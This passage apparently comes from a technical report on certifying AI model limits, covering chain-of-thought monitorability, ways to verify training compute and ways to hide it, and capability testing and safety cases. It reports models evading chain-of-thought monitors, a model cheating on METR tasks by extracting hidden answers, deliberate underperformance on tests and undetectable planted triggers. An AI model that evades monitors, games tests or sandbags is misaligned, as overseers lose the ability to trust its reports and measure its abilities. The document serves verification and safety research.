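A model can get much better at reasoning without writing anything down while its depth stays within a modest limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which Astra had to answer immediately. The tests were used to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. Both figures are very uncertain. Astra scored almost perfectly on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the testers added 10 imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all. However, the raw scores also rose sharply, including from 1% to 55% correct on one set of abstract puzzles.

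Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from extra depth. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, not architecture. But even a small increase in depth might matter. In experiments mentioned in the analysis of Astra's architecture, models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. According to the analysis, though, other differences between the models may explain part of the effect, and looping probably helps less than adding new layers.

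There is also no agreed depth below which a model is safe. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed treating a model as reasoning mainly in text if it never takes more than 100,000 serial steps without producing readable words. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected that this limit is far too high. The circuit complexity specialists he had consulted so far agreed that a depth bound is useful only if it is very low. The mathematical results that support depth bounds describe how problems behave as they grow, and many depend on unproven conjectures. Neither Brown-Cohen and colleagues nor Sheffield and colleagues show that any particular harmful plan needs more than a given number of steps.

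Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth is only a proxy, and they want companies to also measure what models can do without writing down their reasoning. They keep depth as their main measure because testers have no standard way to elicit those abilities and can't test them until the model exists. These seem good reasons to use depth to detect large design changes, which can multiply it by hundreds or thousands, but weaker reasons to be reassured by a factor-of-two difference in depth.

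### When the text stops being readable

Training can make a chain of thought useless to a monitor without changing the depth. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that was trained to keep track of coin flips and penalised for long answers. The model began to abbreviate, and a reader could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about. Under the Redwood rules, its tokens still count as readable.

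Sheffield and colleagues deliberately let a model count as low-depth even if its text is illegible. Requiring legibility would give companies a reason to train the text to look like clean English, which could make it a less faithful record of the reasoning. The researchers also expect legibility to be easier to restore in a low-depth model. The broader definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues can give a different answer. If training makes the tokens unreadable, they no longer break up the path, and the depth of the same architecture can rise from thousands to millions.

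Astra's results fit both sides of this argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could evade chain-of-thought monitors, mostly in tests where it was told to. But OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is roughly what we would expect if the model's depth limited its hidden reasoning, but also if the model hadn't yet learned to hide longer reasoning.

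A producer can test for this by rewording the chain of thought and checking whether the model still reaches the same answers. If its performance drops, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss. But models sometimes do worse with any unfamiliar phrasing, so testers may first train the model briefly on reworded text. The producer would have to repeat this test after each round of training, but would need to recalculate the depth bound only when the architecture or the way the model runs changed.

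## Bounding the computation that went into training

The resources needed to run a model and its serial depth follow from its design, but the computation that went into training it depends on what the producer did, which the finished files don't record.

Regulators want to know how much computation went into training because it gives a rough idea of a model's capability before anyone has tested it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Its producer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. A producer whose model is slightly below the threshold has a reason to prove it. The Commission can change the threshold, so a certificate should give a number of operations instead of the words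 "below the EU limit".

### The usual estimate

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. In training, the program also makes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every weight and costs about twice as much again. For $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, the total is therefore about

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

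$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, or 63% of the EU threshold. The same model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

Like the estimate for running a model, this estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens, so it isn't an upper limit. Those comparisons add about 8% for a model with 80 layers of width 8,192 trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. To save memory, many training programs also discard temporary results and compute them again in the backward pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes model operations, which count each calculation once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats. A certificate has to state which kind it counts, because repeating the whole forward pass raises the factor from 6 to 8 and the total to $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

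### Why a maximum is harder to prove than a minimum

A recipient can count the weights in a file but has to rely on the producer for the number of training tokens. If the producer proves that it trained the model on the 15 trillion tokens, then training took at least $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. To prove that it took no more, the producer must also rule out other work that helped to make the model. Any one of the hypothetical examples below would raise the total above $10^{25}$.

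| Work missing from the record | Operations | New total |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier run on 10 trillion tokens, whose result became the "starting" weights | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Nine discarded attempts at the last trillion tokens | $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Synthetic data: 5 trillion of the training tokens, written by a model with 400 billion weights | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.03 \times 10^{25}$ |
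| Distillation: training that larger model on 15 trillion tokens, so that the smaller one could imitate it | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{25}$ |

No test of the weights alone can determine how much computation went into producing a model, because different amounts can produce the same weights. A producer that makes nine failed attempts before a good one ends up with the same weights as if the good attempt had come first.

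Which work counts as training computation depends on the definition. The preamble to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release. It is less clear whether to count a discarded attempt, which contributes only the knowledge that another version was better, or the training of a larger model by somebody else years ago. The certificate therefore has to list what its total includes.

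### Checking a training transcript

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that the producer give the checker a *training transcript*, containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved during training. The checker could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all its AI developers combined, so Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need less computation.

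One check relies on a model's error being temporarily lower on text it has just trained on. The checker compares the model's error on a sample of that text with its error on text kept out of training. In experiments with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, the difference was largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text and then faded, a pattern that invented checkpoints don't show.

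Choi and colleagues also fix the starting point of training by having the producer hash the whole dataset together with a random number. The hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the data changes both. The checker can generate the correct starting weights and compare them with the producer's, so the producer can't present the result of an earlier run as a random start.

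With a 1% sample of the data, these tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Repeating suspicious parts of the run requires additional computation.

The tests caught a transcript that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, which would hide whatever training the second run had before the join. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the data before it. Undeclared data were harder to find, because the checker can't test whether a model has memorized text that the checker doesn't have. Repeating the part of the run where they were used revealed them, but Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection.

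That weakness matters less for a limit on computation than for detecting a planted backdoor. To take the 70-billion-weight model past $10^{25}$ operations, a producer would have to hide extra training equal to 59% of what it declared. If it spread the extra training evenly over the run, almost any part the checker repeated would give a result different from the one the producer reported.

The method misses other computation completely. The transcript contains the training text but not the computation used to produce it, so a synthetic dataset appears to have required no more computation than a collection of web pages. The transcript also omits discarded attempts. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the data aren't known in advance, though many current models depend on it. The checker also needs the producer's weights and data, and hardware that can repeat parts of the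 run.

### A record made during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, shift most of the work to the producer. Their software adds a record to a *proof tape* each time training updates the weights. The record contains commitments to the data, the weights before and after the update, and the running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. A signature and a hash of the previous record make later changes to the tape detectable.

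Once an update is on the tape, a random draw decides whether the software repeats it. The producer can't know the outcome in advance. In the main tests, the software repeated about 1% of updates and compared the results with the recorded ones.

Recording every weight in full at each update would take too long, so the software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the smaller result. Someone could design a change to the weights that leaves this result the same, but it would have to alter many weights at once. This makes the change easier to catch when the software repeats the update and compares a randomly chosen weight.

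For a model with 2 billion weights on two graphics processors, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The checker reads through the tape on a single processor core, without repeating any training, and needs no more memory for a long tape than for a short one. Checking takes longer for longer runs and larger models.

If each false update has a 1% chance of detection, the chance that all $k$ false updates escape is $0.99^k$, which is about 5% for 300 updates and 0.004% for 1,000. In tests on actual training runs, Liu and Sharma added, removed or replaced data throughout, and they almost always detected changes large enough to poison a model. They also tried to alter a finished 100-million-weight model without changing its recorded fingerprint, and the check caught every altered version they report.

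The formula depends on the number of false updates, not their size, which is a problem for anyone who wants to limit computation. A producer could carry out a long secret run, then swap in the resulting weights during a single recorded update. Liu and Sharma's bound guarantees no more than a 1% chance of catching one false update. They spread their data attacks evenly through the run, so they didn't test this kind of swap. Saving occasional checkpoints and looking for an abrupt change in the weights, as Choi and colleagues do, would be a sensible addition.

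A developer could also do a secret training run before the tape begins. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights because they want the system to work for fine-tuning, and they assume that the checker can inspect those weights. A checker who wants to limit total training computation should insist on starting weights generated from an agreed seed. Someone who knows the update program can calculate the total number of operations, which the tape doesn't give, by multiplying the operations in one update by the number of updates. This total still leaves out the computation used for synthetic data, distillation and discarded attempts.

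The trusted base includes the recording program, which runs on the producer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to make the signing keys hard to extract, and they assume that the producer can't forge its behaviour. They gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and told it to produce a false but valid tape. The agent failed after eight hours. They call this a minimal exercise, not a professional security audit. A company trying to avoid regulation could spend far longer trying to forge a tape.

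### Proving the result instead of the run

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the recording program, but proving every update is very slow. One earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove one update to an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 18,000 updates, the number in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about six months even for a network that small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development.

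*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this burden by proving the model's score on a test instead. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token, and an acceptable range. The producer commits to the model's weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. The producer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score without revealing the weights.

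For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the reported time to generate a proof is 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it takes less than half a second. The proofs are 17 to 20 MiB. For a 13-billion-weight model, generating the proof takes 131 seconds. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the producer does this only once per checkpoint.

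Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately, using arrays of made-up numbers with the right dimensions, and added up the times according to how often each model uses the operation. They did not time complete proofs for real models, and some figures in their comparison of model sizes are interpolated. They had sole use of a graphics processor, and found that sharing it could make the process up to 70 times slower. The totals are useful estimates, but a working system may take longer.

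The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the model was trained, because the proof doesn't cover training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each update was carried out correctly from proofs that a checkpoint reaches a certain score. A model would get the same proof whether its producer trained it for a year, distilled it from a larger model or stole it. *zkLLMPoT* therefore provides evidence about what a model can do on the chosen texts, but doesn't set an upper limit on the computation that went into training it.

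### Accounting for every chip

In *compute accounting*, a checker starts with the producer's hardware instead of searching one model's history for missing work. Chips can perform only so many operations in a given time. If the producer can show what its chips were doing for nearly all of that time, they had little capacity left for a secret training run.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Whenever the chip passes on a result, the monitor would attach a signed receipt for the operations that produced it. Receipts for a finished model would lead back to its random starting weights.

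Adding up the receipts can count the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 100 operations and sends the result to two others, which each do 50 more before a fourth chip combines their results. The two receipts show 150 operations each, which add up to 300, but the chips did only 200 before the last step because both receipts include the same first 100.

The monitors could combine detailed receipts into a single statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the details. They could also confirm that a chip was idle.

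Consider a cluster of 4,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it can perform at most

$$4{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 34.6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Its receipts might look like this:

| Use of the cluster | Capacity, in units of $10^{24}$ operations |
|---|---|
| Training the certified model | 6.3 |
| Answering customers' requests | 9.0 |
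| Other experiments | 3.0 |
| Idle time and waiting for data | 15.3 |
| No receipt | 1.0 |
| Total | 34.6 |

Even if all the unexplained capacity went into the certified model, its training took at most $7.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations on this cluster. If the other experiments also contributed, for example as discarded attempts, the limit rises to $10.3 \times 10^{24}$, which is too high to show that the model is below the EU threshold. The checker therefore needs to know what each workload was for, as well as its size. A workload described as "answering customers' requests", for example, could conceal the production of synthetic data.

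The receipts must also count operations in the same way. If the producer declares a hardware operation count that includes repeating the forward pass, but never repeats it, the producer can claim $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a training run that took only $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ and use the other $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ for something else.

A small producer may not need receipts. It could instead show that it never had access to more than 1,000 such chips, and had them for only 100 days, which would limit it to $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. It would still have to account for any weights or synthetic data it got from others.

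### Chips that nobody declared

Compute accounting covers only the chips on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its conclusion to activity "among the computing clusters being accounted for". Another 2,000 chips in an undeclared building could perform $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, which is more than the declared training run used.

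Receipts would make it difficult to bring weights from that building into the declared run, because the weights would have no recorded history. Synthetic text is easier to bring in, since it looks like any other training data. Petrie and colleagues call this an open problem but think it is probably solvable. A producer could also train parts of a larger system separately to keep each part below the limit. Further training on undeclared chips after the certificate is issued is less of a concern, because it would change the model's hash.

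To support a limit on the total, the certificate therefore needs separate evidence that the list of chips is complete. Sales records and inspections could help. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a data centre could prove that all the chips it bought are connected there, and that response times could confirm a chip's approximate location. Neither method finds chips the producer rented under another name or older ones without a monitor. If the evidence is weak, the certificate can support only a limit for named clusters between two dates, and it should include the assumption about other hardware.

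The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues describe don't exist yet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that achieving high physical security could take several years. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for existing data centres. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic, and the checker could later demand the data behind a random sample of hashes and have the work repeated in a secure room. This system doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, but it does require guards, inspections and further checks for hidden workloads.

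Cankaya also expects that total training computation, even when verified, reveals too little to detect secret AI development, and wants evidence about each workload. The total also reveals too little to measure how dangerous a model is. Two models can each take $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, one on general text and the other largely on software vulnerabilities, and a certificate that gives only the total can't distinguish them.

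## Bounding a dangerous capability by testing

Models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in what they can do, so a limit on a dangerous capability has to come from tests of the model itself. If a model breaks into a program once, it has the ability to do so, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have used a poor prompt, too little computing time or the wrong tools. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while a certificate needs an upper bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), which considers who should be accountable for AI-assisted hacking, recommends that producers publish capability scores as lower bounds and disclose how they obtained them. Statistics provides only part of the argument needed to turn such a score into an upper bound.

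### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. By the same rule as for violations of a limit, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about $3/300$, or 1% per attempt. One success would raise this bound to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

An attacker may be able to try many times, however. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

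$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Ruling out a persistent attacker by trial alone is expensive. Suppose the attacker can make $m$ attempts, and the tester wants 95% confidence that the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 5%. The success rate $p$ must be low enough that $(1-p)^m \ge 0.95$, and the tester needs enough clean trials to exclude any higher rate. The number of trials is

$$n = m\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58m,$$

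or 58 for every attempt the attacker can afford. If an attempt costs 10 dollars, an attacker with 50,000 dollars can make 5,000 of them, and the tester would have to spend about 2.9 million dollars.

Some targets limit how often an attacker can retry. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from targets that react, such as a login page that locks after several wrong passwords. A certificate can allow for fewer attempts against targets that react, as long as it states which kind of target it covers.

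Testers often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solved a task in $c$ of $k_0$ runs, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{k_0-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{k_0}{k}.$$

With 1 success in 12 runs, pass@6 is 50%. With no successes in 12 runs, the pass@$k$ formula gives 0% for every $k$, but the true success rate could still be as high as 22% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 12 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

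All these limits assume independent trials. If the 300 failures were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either can or can't do a given task, repeating a task adds almost no information. The tester effectively has 30 trials, and the limit on the share of tasks the model can do is 9.5%. The limits also assume that the tested tasks are representative of the ones the claim covers. Larch-8B's result, for example, applies only to the collection its testers drew their programs from.

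Small samples leave a wide range of plausible rates even when both assumptions hold. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), GPT-4o failed a security-testing task in 39% of 18 runs, and the 95% interval for its failure rate ran from 20% to 61%. More runs would narrow that interval but wouldn't help with the remaining assumption, that the elicitation stays fixed. The limit holds only for the prompts, tools and budget that the testers used, and an attacker could use better ones.

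### From a score to a limit

Testers can do several things to support a claim that other people would do little better:

- They search for the prompts, tools and division of work that get the highest score, and stop only when new ideas no longer help.
- They remove the model's refusals and train it on the dangerous task.
- They let people with the skills of likely attackers work alongside it.
- They allow it as many tokens and attempts as those attackers could pay for.
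- They set tasks easier than the real attack, so that a model which fails them should also fail at the attack.
- They certify a limit above the highest score, as a margin for methods that nobody has tried.

Testers have to put as much effort into eliciting the capability as the attackers covered by the claim would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to scale its elicitation to the resources attackers would have, but calls for more detail on what the developer assumes those resources are.

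### How far later methods exceed first scores

The best-studied way to raise a model's score is to give it more computing time while it works on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger computing budgets than testers usually allow. Each model made ten attempts at every task. Within an attempt, it could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, and the software summarised older text when the model's context window filled up. The gains in the table are averages over the six models.

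| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

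The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Still, the usual scores did not show which tests had room for improvement.

Further submissions also helped more when the model got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the software marked the model's answers right or wrong. Hackers often get such feedback without help, because they can see whether an attack worked.

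For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues used existing results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Ten models had attempted 71 challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, meaning that ten times as many tokens would have raised each model's score by at least 1 percentage point if the trend had continued.

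AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so even a poor attacker could afford the larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. They had the same chance of completing 14-hour tasks, approximately, when the budget was 50 million tokens.

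AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. A hypothetical model that solves 20% of tasks with 10 million tokens and gains 4 points with each doubling would solve 40% after five doublings, at 320 million tokens. At AISI's prices, an attempt of that size would cost at most a few hundred dollars. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens could not justify a 25% limit on the model's success rate at larger budgets, however many attempts the model had made. A success rate that levels off as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or time can also flatten it.

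Attackers can also spend computing time improving the system before they use it. Wei and colleagues tested an openly available model with 32 billion weights on 36 hacking challenges written for high school students. They used at most the equivalent of 8 hours on one H100 GPU, with no help from people or stronger models. The model could retry tasks, revise its own prompts, learn from its successes or reorganise the software around it. These changes raised its success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of academic AI testing, cites evidence that on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation method can affect the score much more than changing the model version.

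Each improved score is only a lower bound on the model's capability, so these studies can't show how far the full capability lies above it. They do show that a limit set a few points above a first score deserves little confidence when that score came from one prompt and a modest budget.

### Training a model to do its worst

A certificate for open weights also has to cover what an attacker could achieve by training the model further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate this before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, a good training system and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own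 best training methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Removing refusals made the largest difference on a set of written questions about biological threats. The original model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. A limit based on the original score would have reflected the model's refusals rather than its knowledge.

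For biology, Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on specialist questions and on using a web browser. They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. A model at the High level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about equally well.

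For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 competition challenges and tested it on harder ones intended for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. They then tried other methods, including having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and none added more than four percentage points. In tests on five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. The researchers expected that a security professional could complete all five.

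That score of zero is for the model working alone. Someone who could supply the hints or who kept trying might get further. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated the curve of scores against attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

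According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. The study supports that conclusion better than an ordinary test of the released model could, because the trainers had better methods than most attackers and could compare the model with o3. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

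*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which offers guidance for producers of open models, says that attempts to tamper with a model give "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests. That is true only if the testers are at least as good at tampering as the attackers. Otherwise the result is a higher lower bound on the model's dangerous capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it's still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour when people can modify it.

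Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tested Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models with and without their safeguards and found that the gap in dangerous capability widened with model size. It estimated the models' dangerous knowledge indirectly, from harmless questions.

A producer has a stronger argument if the model never learned the dangerous material. The Singapore Consensus cites a 2025 experiment that removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to later training on the subject as safeguards added after the original training did. Partial removal may do much less. OpenAI roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in the training data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. Tse and colleagues write that a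 model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool.

### When the result depends on what counts as success

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 programming tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

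| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. A certificate with a 50-hour limit would look well supported under that rule and wrong under the other two, even though the model and its runs were the same. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day, so the two higher estimates are far beyond anything METR tested.

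METR's usual rule counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, which can make an upper limit on its ability too low. A model that copies the answer might also have been able to do the work. Counting the run as a success assumes that it could have, which may be reasonable in a test of hacking, where finding a hole in the test software is close to the ability that worries people. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but here it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. The best remedy is to repair the holes and run the tasks again. Until then, the certificate has to state the scoring rule and how many runs it affected.

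METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on long-term trends and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The inability argument

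A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. For an AI model, the simplest kind is the *inability argument*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

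Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out such an argument for hacking. One of the dangers they consider is that a model could help a technical person with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a trainee security specialist. In simplified form, the argument has four premises:

1. The testers have identified the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm.
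2. If the model could help in any of those ways, it would also reach the pass mark on certain test tasks.
3. It did not reach the pass mark.
4. The testers got as much out of the model as the attackers could.

If all four are true, the model can't give attackers the help in question.

**Knowing the easiest routes to harm.** Goemans and colleagues limit the argument to familiar kinds of attack, because nobody can write a test for a kind that doesn't exist yet. For new kinds, they rely on monitoring how people use the model and withdrawing it if necessary, which a producer of open weights can't do. The list of familiar attacks may also be incomplete, because governments keep some methods secret. Larch-8B's certificate avoids the problem by making a claim only about programs from one collection. The recipient then has to judge how relevant that collection is to the attacks they fear.

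**Choosing tasks that the model would have to pass.** AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard, so a model might fail a beginner's exercise and still manage part of a real attack. Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model can't carry out an attack when the test task is a step that every version of the attack must include. For example, if an attack requires finding a flaw in a large program, failure to find similar flaws in small programs is good evidence that the model can't carry it out.

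The pass mark also has to be justified. Testers need to know how well people at each skill level do on the same tasks, but AISI has timed experts on only about a third of its narrow hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company eager to release a model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on. An outsider should choose the tasks, or at least review the choice.

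**The model falls short of the pass mark.** The confidence limits apply only to this premise, and a recipient can also ask for proof that the test ran as reported. The score should cover people using the model as well as the model working alone. In an uplift experiment, volunteers try the tasks with and without the model's help. Such experiments are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than criminals. A skilled attacker could also build an agent around the model that does better than a person typing questions into it, so the testers need results for both the agent and the person.

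**Matching the attackers' efforts.** For claims about the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues say testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training until no known approach would predictably yield a large gain. Outside testers often lack the time for this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that short testing periods lead to shallow elicitation and low confidence in the results. A state may also have private collections of software flaws to train on, which no independent tester can match.

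Two further problems would remain even with unlimited time. Models may deliberately underperform when tested. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can in some cases plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test can detect.

Doubts about the premises add up. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later work could assign probabilities. If a recipient gives each of the four premises a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 60% likely, because the four 10% risks might not overlap and would then total 40%. If the risks are independent, the minimum is 66%. "95% confidence" in a certificate usually covers only the statistical uncertainty in the score. To be 95% sure of the conclusion without assuming anything about how the risks overlap, the recipient would need to be almost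 99% sure of each premise.

The argument is most persuasive when a model falls far short of the pass mark. A small model that can't complete the first step of an attack, even with expert help and further training, leaves a lot of room for error in the other premises. For the most capable models, the argument may no longer work for hacking. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tested by AISI was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Once a model can do that, its producer has to argue from safeguards and restricted access instead, which no longer hold once the weights are released.

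### Choosing the margin

Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds in case others elicit more capability from a model than its testers did, but there is no accepted way to set the margin. Tse and colleagues want a wider margin for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because one skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and people without those skills can then download it.

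A testing firm could use its past certifications as a starting point for setting a margin. Larch-8B's cyber claim is valid for six months. Suppose the firm had followed 19 earlier models for six months after certifying each one, and had recorded how far each model's best known score rose. If Larch-8B were typical of the group, its score would have a 1 in 20 chance of rising by more than any of the others had. The firm could add the largest past rise to its measured limit and explain exactly where the margin came from.

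However, AISI finds that newer models benefit more from large token budgets than older ones do. Over the past year, the best models' progress on its hacking tasks looked about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A margin based on older models would therefore tend to be too small, and the firm would also miss any improvement that attackers kept secret.

The 20% limit for Larch-8B leaves a margin of 8.5 points above the statistical limit of 11.5%. That may be enough if the firm has already trained the model on similar programs, spent most of the 50,000 dollars and seen the score level off. If it made only one attempt at each of the 100 programs, it tested a small part of what the budget allows, because at 10 dollars an attempt, 50,000 dollars would pay for 50 attempts at each program. The firm might then need a limit of 60% or more to be reasonably safe. A customer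 would learn more from the measured 6%, published as a lower bound with the methods and budget used to measure it.

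## Proving limits from the weights

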